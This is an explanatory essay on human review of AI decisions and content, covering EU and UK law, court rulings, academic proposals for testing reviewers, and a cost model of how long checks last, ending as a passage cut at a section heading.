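In October 2020 Instagram's software removed a Brazilian user's post about the symptoms of breast cancer because some of its photographs showed nipples. The company's rules allowed such pictures for health awareness, and a title in Portuguese explained the post's purpose. Facebook (now Meta) restored the post after its Oversight Board, a panel it had set up to rule on disputed posts, took up the case. The Board concluded in January 2021 that the removal pointed to a lack of proper human oversight. It recommended letting users appeal to a person when software removes a post for nudity.

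Platforms often argue that people supply context that software misses. This argument has weakened since 2020, because current AI models can easily read a title in Portuguese. It still holds for a threat that makes sense only to someone who knows the local dispute behind it. But it assumes that the reviewer sees the context, and a moderator with a cropped image and ten seconds may have no more context than the classifier did.

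A second argument is that human review helps the people a decision affects. People often can't find out why an AI system reached its result, so they struggle to tell whether it treated them unfairly. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an introductory page on the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, gives the examples of a job application and a claim for public benefits. Applicants can ask a human decision-maker for reasons and point out facts the software didn't have.

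Human review helps people get an explanation only if the reviewer has reasons to give. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag*, a short essay, describes a system at the American health insurer Cigna that reportedly let company doctors refuse claims in batches, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. A doctor approved every refusal, but could hardly have explained one from the patient's records. The essay proposes measuring accountability by what the affected person can do about a decision, including whether they can contest it and force a correction.

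Another argument rests on ordinary professional duty. A translator who accepts a fee to correct a text, knows both languages and could have turned the job down has promised a correct text. Clients would have little reason to pay for checking if checkers owed them nothing for careless work. This argument depends on the fee and deadline being adequate for the work.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that answerability can begin earlier. They write about AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. They argue that whoever sets an agent's goals and limits owes others an explanation of what it does, even without being at fault, because that person could have taken precautions beforehand. In a content pipeline, this would point to the manager who sets the time limit, as Davies's rule does.

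Supporters of human review know that it can fail. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents oversight as a way to reduce risks, but notes that overseers can miss errors and add mistakes and biases of their own. It also warns against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it, which is close to Elish's moral crumple zone. The paper defines oversight as a deliberate activity and judges its effectiveness by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. A reviewer who approves everything would fail that test, but the legal tests are less demanding.

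### What applies in December 2026

The table shows the main rules as they stood in early December 2026. A controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Under the AI Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market, while a deployer uses one in its professional work.

| Rule | When it applies | Who holds the duty | Maximum fine |
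|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Since May 2018 | Controllers | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Since February 2026 | Controllers | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | Since February 2024 for platforms generally | Online platforms, except most small ones | 6% of worldwide turnover |
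| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | From December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | Providers (14) and deployers (26) of high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Since 2 August 2026 | Deployers | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | National laws due by 2 December 2026 | Digital labour platforms | Same ceiling as the GDPR |

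The fines apply to organisations, and none of these rules lets a regulator fine an employed reviewer for missing an error. But apart from a limited protection in the Platform Work Directive, none of them stops the organisation from disciplining the reviewer afterwards. They also set no minimum time per item or minimum pay for reviewers.

The biggest recent change is the delay to the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, most of which were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act that July. According to its preamble, compliance was harder than expected because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had by then published only one of the harmonised standards, on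 quality management for AI providers.

The same regulation softened a rule that already covered reviewers. Since February 2025, the AI Act had required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff, and others operating AI on their behalf, understood AI well enough. Providers and deployers now only have to take measures to support that understanding. The rule still covers people working on a deployer's behalf, which should include a vendor's reviewers.

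### Decisions about people

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it or when the person explicitly consents. An organisation relying on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

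Since the right covers only *solely* automated decisions, a company can try to escape it by adding a person. In guidance revised in February 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said that a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". An employee who routinely applies the software's result without influencing it does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data, and the review must be more than "a token gesture".

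Judges applied a similar standard to Uber, which had closed the accounts of drivers in Britain and Portugal on suspicion of fraud. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's explanation that specialists in Kraków had investigated the software's warnings and that two employees had to agree on a closure. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, finding that the human involvement was not much more than a purely symbolic act. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers first.

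Two signatures were therefore not enough, and Uber had to show that its staff had really taken part. The appeal court ordered Uber to give the drivers information about the decisions, and in October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply in the cases of two drivers. The judgments did not penalise the employees in Kraków.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A lender had refused somebody a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which would explain its calculation only in general terms. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks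 to refuse a loan.

In effect, the Court looked at the override rate. It was also concerned that applicants would be left without an explanation, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. The judgment suggests that when an organisation buys a classifier from another company, both may have duties if the person making the final decision nearly always follows the score. Under this reasoning, it is no defence that the software is usually right, because Article 22 concerns who decides, not how accurate the decision is.

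In February 2025 the Court clarified the right to an explanation in a case about an Austrian mobile phone company that had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A reviewer who sees only a score can't give that account.

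Much content work falls outside Article 22. Removing one holiday photograph would rarely have a legal or similarly significant effect, although closing the account of someone who earns a living on the platform might. Reviewers may have a stronger claim than users, because software often makes decisions about them too. In a case against the ride-hailing company Ola, the Amsterdam District Court held in 2021 that automated deductions from drivers' earnings fell under Article 22. Vivian, the former worker in Kenya, described something similar, saying that an automated quality assessment could affect bonuses. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 contains a right much like the one in Article 22. To use it, a worker would need to know whether a person had taken part in the assessment, which is hard to find out from outside the vendor.

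Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new provisions, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated analysis of personal characteristics. Ministers can also make regulations on whether particular arrangements count as meaningful human involvement.

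Companies in Britain now have more freedom to automate significant decisions, unless they use sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell people about those decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These duties don't apply if a company can show meaningful human involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, has long said in its guidance on AI that reviewers must weigh the AI's recommendation themselves and be able to go against it, so nominal review shouldn't count as meaningful involvement in Britain either. But a company that wrongly counts it won't notify the people affected, so they may not know there is anything to challenge.

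### Appeals against platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, addresses the argument about context most directly. A platform may remove a post without human involvement, but it must normally give the user a statement of reasons, including whether it used automated means, and allow at least six months for a complaint. Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff", and not solely by automated means.

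The DSA requires "supervision" by "appropriately qualified" staff, which is weaker than requiring staff to make the decisions. One employee overseeing software that handles a thousand appeals a day might satisfy the text, although the preamble refers to human review where platforms use automated means. The DSA also doesn't define "appropriately qualified". A platform that sends a complaint in Tigrinya to someone who can't read the language would have trouble defending itself, but one that gives a fluent reader 20 seconds to review it might not.

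In October 2025 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram did not seem to let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals. Meta denied breaking the law. If the Commission is right, the person deciding an appeal had little more context than the moderator or automated system that removed the post.

The platform remains responsible for human review even when a vendor's staff do the work. Users who lose an appeal can take it to a certified dispute body, and the platform pays that body's fees if the user wins. The body can't impose a binding solution, but careless appeal reviews can still cost the platform money. The largest platforms must also publish how many people moderate content in each official EU language, along with their qualifications and training. Anyone can compare those figures with the number of appeals, but only roughly, because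 the same people often do other moderation work.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

Springlex's *Article 14 Human oversight*, an annotated copy of Article 14 of the AI Act, gives the basic rule that high-risk systems must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider has to build the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

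Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A reviewer with no power to reject an output would not meet this standard. The article does not specify whether "support" includes time, so it is unclear whether a reviewer who can reject outputs but has only ten seconds to review each one would meet it.

The most precise rule covers systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. Under Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX, a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border control. Even for these systems, the Act does not specify how long the two people must spend.

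These articles would not apply to most content pipelines anyway. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking, but not ordinary content moderation or translation. The Act therefore does not require a human overseer for a social network's moderation classifier. The list does include tools for managing workers, so from December 2027 the Act probably will require an overseer for software that evaluates the moderators, at least if that software falls within its territorial reach.

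Baum and colleagues also argue that requirements like Article 14 are based on the idea that a person can step in at identifiable points, whereas an AI agent may take a long series of small actions that each look harmless. Reviewing all of them would cancel the benefit of using an agent. They propose that the person in charge set rules, limits and triggers for human intervention in advance, inspect the record afterwards and then revise the rules, and they think this is arguably compatible with Article 14. Reviewers would approve fewer individual actions and work more on the instructions, though somebody would still have to read the record.

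### Protecting the overseers

The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024, covers companies that use automated systems to organise paid work, from food delivery to online tasks. Under Article 10, a platform must employ enough people to oversee those systems and give them the training and authority to override automated decisions. The platform may not dismiss them, discipline them or otherwise treat them badly for doing so. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. The worker can demand written reasons and ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply.

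The rule against reprisals is the only one here that directly addresses the danger in Doctorow's radiology example. People who risk their jobs each time they overrule the software will soon stop doing it, so protecting them makes substantive review more likely. An employer could still decline to renew a reviewer's contract and give another reason.

The protection covers only people who oversee the software that manages workers, and a content moderator who overrules a classifier has no equivalent right. Data labellers in the EU who find tasks through a platform can benefit from the rule on closing accounts. That rule would not have helped the Kenyan labellers who lost access to Remotasks in 2024, even if the directive had applied then, because the directive covers only work performed in the EU.

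EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to pass national laws, but workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their own country has put it into law.

### AI text and the exemption from labelling

Article 50(4) of the AI Act bears most directly on written content. Since 2 August 2026, deployers have had to label AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't need a label if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it, so the law encourages human review without requiring it.

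In its guidelines on the article, the European Commission (2026) defines human review as a "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by people who know the subject, and it requires them to check the facts. Spell-checking, automated review and merely having an editorial policy do not qualify, nor does quick approval by an editor who has not engaged with the text. If AI makes a substantive change after a person has signed off, the text loses the exemption. These guidelines are the Commission's interpretation, and the EU's courts could read the article differently.

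Post-editors fit this definition well. The Commission lists an AI-supported translation of a human-written article among the texts that need no label after human review. But it doesn't count purely grammatical correction as review, so a post-editor who tidies up the sentences without looking at the original probably wouldn't qualify. Chatbot raters don't fit at all if, as Google says, their scores don't directly affect its models, because they haven't reviewed any particular published text.

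Publishers can also sign a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission announced the final version on 10 June in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). According to Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), signatories commit to policies for human review or editorial control before publication and to having someone hold editorial responsibility. Media companies that already follow editorial standards may rely on their existing procedures.

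Other signatories must describe the staff and organisational measures they devote to review, but they don't have to record each check. By 18 November 2026, 219 organisations, including the Lithuanian news site 15min, had signed the part of the code for deployers, according to a list from the European Commission (2026).

The definition of a deployer could include freelancers, since it covers any person who uses an AI system under their own authority for professional purposes. A European freelancer in Marco Buscaglia's position, who secretly asks a chatbot for a reading list and sells it to a newspaper, might be the deployer rather than the newspaper. The maximum fine for small businesses is the lower of €15 million and 3 per cent of turnover, so a freelancer with a turnover of €30,000 would face at most €900, far less than losing the client would cost.

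### A publisher with 500 articles a day and two checkers

Suppose a European news company with an annual turnover of €4 million publishes 500 AI-written articles a day about local politics, health and personal finance. Two employees check them before publication, and the company would prefer not to label the articles as AI-written because it fears losing readers.

The articles fall within Article 50(4) because an AI system wrote them, the public can read them, and they inform people about matters of public interest. A paywall would make no difference. Any AI-written horoscopes or short stories the company published would probably need no label under this rule.

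The company easily meets one of the two conditions for the exemption, because as publisher it can hold editorial responsibility itself. The Commission expects it to make the responsible person, role or company easy to find, with contact details. In principle the company could name an individual instead, even one of the checkers, but that person must hold ultimate legal responsibility for publication, which an ordinary checker doesn't have.

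The company will struggle to meet the other condition, human review. Two people working eight hours each without a break have about 115 seconds per article. A 400-word article takes about 100 seconds to read at an ordinary pace, which leaves 15 seconds to check every name, figure and quotation. The checkers might catch an absurd headline, but they can't check the facts, so the review is nominal and the company needs to label the articles.

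If a proper check takes 12 minutes, which is an assumption and probably a low one, the two checkers can handle 80 articles a day. The company could publish those without a label and label the other 420. Checking all 500 would take 100 hours a day and require 13 checkers. At €20 an hour, the 11 extra people would cost €1,760 a day, or about €3.50 per article, while a label costs almost nothing.

Some cheaper arrangements would not qualify for the exemption. Thoroughly checking a random tenth of the articles would not exempt the rest, because each text must itself have gone through review. Having a second AI system check the facts and a human take a quick look afterward is close to an example the Commission gives of a failed review. Article 50(4) bases the exemption on human involvement, whether or not that makes the text more reliable, so an article checked by a very accurate AI system oddly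 needs a label, while one checked by a competent but less accurate person does not.

The company could also lose the exemption even after a good check. Say an employee spends 12 minutes checking an article about a new medicine, and that night the publishing software rewrites two paragraphs to attract more search traffic. The employee's approval no longer covers the article, so the company has to label it or have someone check it again.

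If the company leaves the labels off, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the national authority, which can also investigate on its own initiative. Without a log of individual checks, the authority may struggle to show what happened to a particular article, but it can still ask how many people did the checking and work out how many articles each one handled. The company might reply that it is a media organisation following its existing editorial procedures. The Commission allows this, but it excludes approval without real engagement. If the authority rejects the defence, it could fine the company up to €120,000, which is the limit because 3 per cent of the company's turnover is lower than €15 million.

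The fine would be for the missing label, not for any error in an article. The company complies with Article 50(4) if an employee carefully checks an unlabelled article but misses a false claim, or if it labels all 500 articles and half of them are wrong. People harmed by a false article would have to rely on other law, such as defamation.

The checkers are in a weaker position than the company. Article 50(4) does not prevent the company from dismissing the checker who approved a false article in 115 seconds. EU whistleblower rules protect workers, including freelancers and contractors' staff, who report breaches of the AI Act, so a checker who told the authority that the reviews were a pretence should have some protection. The AI Act does not protect a checker who keeps rejecting articles and falls behind.

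## The argument that the organisation should answer for its reviewers

Some legal scholars and computer scientists would go further than the labelling rule. They argue that an organisation like the publisher, which relies on human review, should have to show beforehand that its reviewers can catch errors, and should bear the loss when errors get through anyway.

### Green's two claims

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examines 41 laws, guidelines and official documents. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does, 14 stress the official's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. All of them assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes.

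Most of the studies Green cites suggest that people oversee algorithms poorly. Police in London, who were free to ignore a live facial recognition system, judged its matches correct at three times the actual rate. American judges do overrule software that scores defendants' risk, but often to detain people it would have released. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. The job itself is also odd, because organisations adopt software that outperforms their staff and then ask the same staff to check its output.

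Much of this evidence concerns predictions, and a judge can't look up whether a defendant will reoffend. Green's claim therefore applies better to ambiguous moderation decisions than to mistranslations or invented book titles, which somebody can check against a source. Even with predictions, though, staff who screened child welfare cases in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

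Green also claims that oversight policies make it easier to excuse flawed systems. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match. The three companies behind the technology blamed the officers, as did the police chief, who attributed the failure to "a horrible investigation". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated better, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they put such a system into use.

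An organisation can also promote its algorithm as accurate, then point to the human reviewer when the algorithm is criticised. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of the algorithm it used to decide what help job seekers should get. When critics objected, the service described the same algorithm as only a "second opinion" that a person would review.

Green wants a government agency to write a report justifying its use of an algorithm, with evidence that people can oversee it, rather than simply remove the person. The evidence would come from experiments, first with ordinary volunteers and then with the staff who would do the job. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report before the agency could start using the algorithm, and the agency would then keep tracking how staff override it. Green would have everyone assume that the oversight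 doesn't work until the agency proves otherwise. Green also wants to ban some uses, including police facial recognition, because better oversight would only make them look more acceptable.

Only part of this proposal fits content pipelines, because a private platform has no city council to approve its moderation software, but the burden of proof still applies. In the Amsterdam case, Uber had to show that its employees had really taken part in the decisions, but only after drivers had lost their accounts and gone to court. Under Green's proposal, the company would have to provide that evidence before closing any accounts.

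### What the reviewer is there to do

An organisation can't prove that its review works without saying what the review is for. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles a person might play: correcting errors, taking over when the system breaks down, giving reasons, preserving the dignity of the people affected, being accountable, showing that something has been done, slowing the process, keeping a job in existence, and helping users deal with the software. One person can fill several of these roles at once.

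Crootof and colleagues think it may be fair to hold a person responsible if they have the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. Someone who lacks these may be only a "liability sponge", a term they take from Elish and Tim Hwang. Each role needs different powers. A reviewer who corrects errors must be able to change the result. One who explains decisions must understand how the machine reached them, but needn't be able to change them. A liability sponge may only need to be present.

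Crootof and colleagues recommend that lawmakers state the reviewer's role or make companies state it. A company that defended its description well could get lighter supervision, while one that refused to give a description or gave an inaccurate one could face a fine or a presumption of bad faith. They suspect, surely rightly, that designers "will be loath" to admit to wanting a liability sponge. But a company that writes "error correction" instead has made a claim that others can test.

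*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) proposes replacing claims that a human is in the loop with "explicit tests of reviewing power", to establish whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection to judge independently. Organisations would set a minimum review budget, name someone responsible for the whole system's safety and decide in advance what failure rate would make them stop using it. They would also track the average time per case, the override rate and the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch.

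Planted errors are especially useful because the tester knows how many there are, whereas a low override rate could reflect either careless reviewers or a very good AI system. But Kasneci and Kasneci wrote a perspective article and did not test the proposal, and the field has no agreed measure. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies and found that researchers often invoked human oversight without stating who reviews, what evidence they rely on, or what authority they have to overrule the AI.

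### How long a check is worth paying for

Tests would tell an organisation whether its reviewers have enough time. Whether it then pays for that time depends on who bears the cost of errors. Suppose the organisation chooses the review time per item, t, that minimises its own cost:

w·t + s·L·e·m(t)

Here w is the wage per second, e is the share of AI outputs that are wrong, L is the total loss an error causes, and m(t) is the share of errors that a reviewer misses after t seconds. The organisation bears a share s of the loss, and the rest falls on users, the public, the vendor or the reviewer.

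The figures in this example are illustrative and don't come from a real pipeline. The wage is $0.002 a second ($7.20 an hour), the error rate is 2 per cent and the loss is $10 per error. The share of errors a reviewer misses after t seconds is m(t) = exp(−t/30), which is 37 per cent after 30 seconds and 14 per cent after a minute.

Each extra second of review costs 0.2 cents. If the organisation bears the whole loss, the first second saves it about 0.67 cents, and later seconds save less because the reviewer has already found the easy errors. If it bears a share s of the loss, it stops paying for review at t = 30·ln(s/0.3) seconds, when another second would save less than it costs.

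| Part of the loss the organisation bears (s) | Review time it pays for | Errors missed per million items | Organisation's cost per item | Everyone's cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 seconds | 6,000 | 13.2 cents | 13.2 cents |
| 0.5 | 15 seconds | 12,000 | 9.1 cents | 15.1 cents |
| 0.3 | None | 20,000 | 6.0 cents | 20.0 cents |

When the organisation bears a smaller share of the loss from an error (s), its own cost falls but the total cost to everyone rises. This can happen without any manager wanting a scapegoat. Penalising the reviewer doesn't make the check longer, and if the organisation recovers some of the loss by docking the reviewer's pay, s falls and the check gets shorter.

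The model also predicts that low wages lead to long checks. If the organisation paid $1.20 an hour, roughly the wage in the Teleperformance contract, it would choose a 90-second check at s = 1 and a 54-second check at s = 0.3. A ten-second limit at that wage could mean that the organisation bears only about 7 per cent of the loss, but it could also mean that its errors cost much less than $10 or that its AI is much more accurate. A short limit therefore doesn't by itself prove that the organisation is escaping the consequences. The organisation also pays the vendor more than the reviewer's wage, which shortens the check it would choose.

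*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a similar rule for financial documents, under which review is worth its cost when the chance that an output is correct is below 1 − r − c/L. Here r is the chance that an error remains after review, c is the cost of the review and L is the loss from an error. In the example, a 36-second check costs 7.2 cents and leaves 0.6 per cent of items wrong. With L at $10, the cut-off is 98.7 per cent, so outputs that are 98 per cent reliable should go to a reviewer. An organisation that counts only its own $3 share of the loss gets a cut-off of 97 per cent and skips the review.

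In practice, s also depends on whether anyone traces an error back to the organisation. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, model how companies comply with India's data protection law and conclude that the probability of detection matters more than the size of the penalty. A large fine for errors that nobody discovers would add little to s.

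### Paying for a reviewer who catches nothing

So far the reviewer's presence hasn't affected s, the organisation's share of each loss. Suppose an organisation without a reviewer would bear half of each loss, and having a person click "approve" cuts this to 30 per cent, even though the click takes two seconds and the person catches no errors.

Without a reviewer, the organisation's cost is 10 cents an item. With a reviewer who just clicks approve, it is 6.4 cents, including 0.4 cents in wages. A 15-second check that left s unchanged would cost 9.1 cents. The cheapest option for the organisation is therefore to hire someone to approve everything, although the public still suffers every error. Doctorow describes this kind of job, and the model shows that creating it can save an organisation money, but not how often organisations do so.

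The law has sometimes treated companies more leniently when a human is involved. *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* describes American doctrines that can shield a manufacturer from liability when a skilled professional stands between it and the user. Congress also exempted some medical software from regulation if a person can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Those rules concern manufacturers and trained professionals, and a platform would have trouble arguing that a moderator with ten seconds per post is a learned intermediary. But Coffman's experiment with intermediaries suggests that a reviewer could reduce public blame of the platform even where no legal doctrine applies.

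Regulators could avoid rewarding empty review by making the reduction in the organisation's share, s, depend on a test. Suppose the share falls from 50 to 30 per cent only if reviewers catch 70 per cent of planted errors, which takes 36 seconds an item. Providing this full check would cost the organisation 9.0 cents, compared with 9.1 cents for its best choice without the reduction, so it would just be worth doing. Slightly different numbers would reverse the result, so a regulator would need to know the real costs before setting the reward.

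### If organisations drop human review

Organisations might respond to this by getting rid of the reviewers. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that companies already have strong economic incentives to save the cost of human supervisors by using fully autonomous agents. A law that held organisations liable for errors only when they employed reviewers would strengthen those incentives.

The remedy is to make the organisation bear the whole loss from errors in its output, whoever or whatever approved it. The organisation then pays 20 cents an item without a reviewer and 13.2 cents with one, so it has a reason to keep the reviewer.

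If the AI's error rate fell to 0.6 per cent, even this organisation would not pay for review, and everyone's cost would be only 6 cents. Dropping review would then be right, at least judged by errors. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an environmental AI system. When missing a case cost 5 units, sending uncertain cases to people was slightly more expensive than full automation, at 0.275 against 0.268. When a miss cost 100 units, it was 78.4 per cent cheaper.

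Removing people from a poor system may make it worse, because even weak review may prevent some harm. Crootof and colleagues describe software that Michigan used to detect fraud in unemployment benefits, which accused people and took money from their wages with no human involvement. An audit found that 93 per cent of those accusations were wrong. When a person had reviewed the case, 44 per cent were wrong. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, and the reviewers still let through many false accusations.

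The model counts only errors. People may also want a human to explain a decision or hear an appeal, but an organisation with very accurate software would have no financial reason to provide one, so the law would have to require this separately. The argument also does nothing for reviewers who lose their jobs when the software improves.

### If a small organisation can't pay

A large social network can spread its losses over billions of posts, but a single mistranslated dose of medicine could cost a three-person translation agency more than it owns. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that once liability has a price, success will depend on capital to absorb losses and verified data that makes human oversight cheaper. Large companies are more likely to have both.

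An organisation that answers for its reviewers may find it hard to get insurance. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) starts from the problem that clients can't see whether a provider's human backup is real. A provider can reassure them by promising to pay if the backup fails. If clients can prove only half of the failures, the promise has to be worth twice the loss, so a $100,000 job needs a $200,000 promise, which an agency with $50,000 can't credibly make. Bauer treats the exclusions for generative AI that insurers introduced in January 2026 as leaving providers with only their own capital to back such promises. Bauer runs a compliance consultancy, and the model uses calibrated figures, not measured ones.

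Exempting small organisations would move the loss to their customers without reducing it. An agency whose assets cover a tenth of a possible loss already behaves as if s were 0.1 for that risk, and in the example it would pay for no review. Its lack of money is therefore a reason to require insurance where insurers will sell it, or to make the AI's supplier share the loss. *Humans Outside the Loop* goes further and proposes shifting liability from the humans in the loop to those outside it.

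Shared tests would help too. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that each organisation's checking creates tools and safety knowledge that others can use, so organisations have a reason to do too little of it. A regulator or trade association could pay for a set of planted translation errors that any agency could use. Some small agencies would still stop offering machine translation of medical texts, and their customers would have to pay more for a human translator.

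### If reviewers get careless

Reviewers who know that their employer will be held responsible for every error they miss may stop trying. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the worker and the institution separately because their incentives differ. In its model, a small change in the worker's or the AI's ability can make the worker switch abruptly from checking the output to accepting all of it. An organisation's conscientious reviewers could therefore start approving everything within a month of a modest improvement to the software.

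An organisation that answers to the public can still manage its staff, and it has more reason to find a careless reviewer if it bears the whole loss than if it bears a third of it. Testing reviewers with planted errors would also help it judge them more fairly. If nine in ten colleagues catch an error in the time allowed and one reviewer repeatedly misses errors like it, that reviewer probably needs training or a different job. If only two in ten catch it, the organisation should look at the time limit. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) makes the related argument that failures are often outside the human's control, and that the law should assign responsibility according to how the arrangement works, without "scapegoating".

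Knowing how accurate reviewers are also helps the organisation decide what to send them. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* simulated a reviewer who was right only 70 per cent of the time. A policy that took this into account sent the reviewer 36.8 per cent of cases instead of 44 per cent, and the average cost fell from 1.994 to 1.563. Overall accuracy was still only 84.2 per cent, so better routing did not make up for the reviewer's low accuracy.

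Contracts are a harder problem. Kroll and colleagues list the human in the loop among the ways companies shift liability to users and contractors while AI providers disclaim responsibility for harm. A platform might be liable in law for the whole loss but recover it from the vendor under their contract, reducing the share it actually bears. A vendor that can't afford longer checks at the agreed price may then dock its reviewers' pay. To prevent this, the law would have to limit what the platform can recover when the platform set the time limit, and bar deductions from reviewers for errors that most of their colleagues would also have missed.

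## Content moderation: who bore the consequences

A vendor needs a record of who made an error before it can dock a reviewer's pay for it. In content moderation that record is the accuracy score, and a classifier's mistake can be recorded there as the reviewer's. However, many of the moderators who have lost their jobs since 2025 lost them for reasons unrelated to their scores.

### How a post becomes a score

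Software makes most of Facebook's removals without a human decision. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers January to June 2025, describes three kinds of tool. Rate limits stop accounts from posting at speeds only a bot would reach. Matching software looks for copies of material Meta has already banned. AI classifiers handle new material, and can leave a post alone, show it to fewer people, remove it or send it to a person.

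In those six months Meta removed 23.8 million items from Facebook in the EU, excluding adverts and Marketplace listings. Software removed 19.3 million of them, or 81 per cent, but this share varied greatly by subject.

| Reason for removal | Items removed | Removed by software |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% |
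| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% |

Human reviewers were left with the threats and insults, whose meaning depends on who is talking to whom. They also handled every formal notice of illegal content, including about 650,000 sent by users.

A moderator who opens a suspected threat works through a fixed series of questions. Does the post threaten somebody, or does it describe or condemn violence? Is the target a real person or group? Does a more serious rule also apply? The moderator then typically leaves the post up, deletes it, covers it with a warning or passes it to a specialist, and has to record which rule it broke. Meta gives some moderators a tool that highlights slurs and the names of dangerous organisations, with pop-up definitions.

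In 2019 Casey Newton of The Verge reported on a Facebook moderation site in Phoenix, Arizona, run by the vendor Cognizant. Moderators had about 30 seconds per item and handled up to 400 items a day. Auditors checked 50 or 60 of the roughly 1,500 decisions each moderator made in a week, and Facebook staff checked some of the auditors' work. Removing the right post under the wrong rule counted as a mistake. The accuracy target was 95 per cent, and a moderator could lose the job over a few errors a week. One auditor told Newton that moderators had tried to intimidate auditors into changing marks, and that the auditor had started bringing a gun to work.

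A sample of 50 is small for a decision like that. Three mistakes give a score of 94 per cent, below the target. A moderator who is right 95 per cent of the time will make at least three mistakes in about 46 weeks out of 100, and one who is right 97 per cent of the time will still miss the target about one week in five.

A moderator's accuracy score also depends on the mix of posts. Suppose 80 of every 100 posts in a queue are easy and a moderator gets 99 per cent of them right. The other 20 are ambiguous, and the moderator gets 80 per cent of those right, for an average score of about 95 per cent. Then the company improves its classifier so that it handles 60 of the easy posts. The same moderator, just as good at the job, now averages 89.5 per cent and misses the target about nine weeks in ten. These figures are invented, but Aman, the moderator from Tigray, described much the same thing.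 An employer could avoid this by lowering the target as the queue gets harder, or by scoring only the posts on which several auditors agree.

### How often the decisions are wrong

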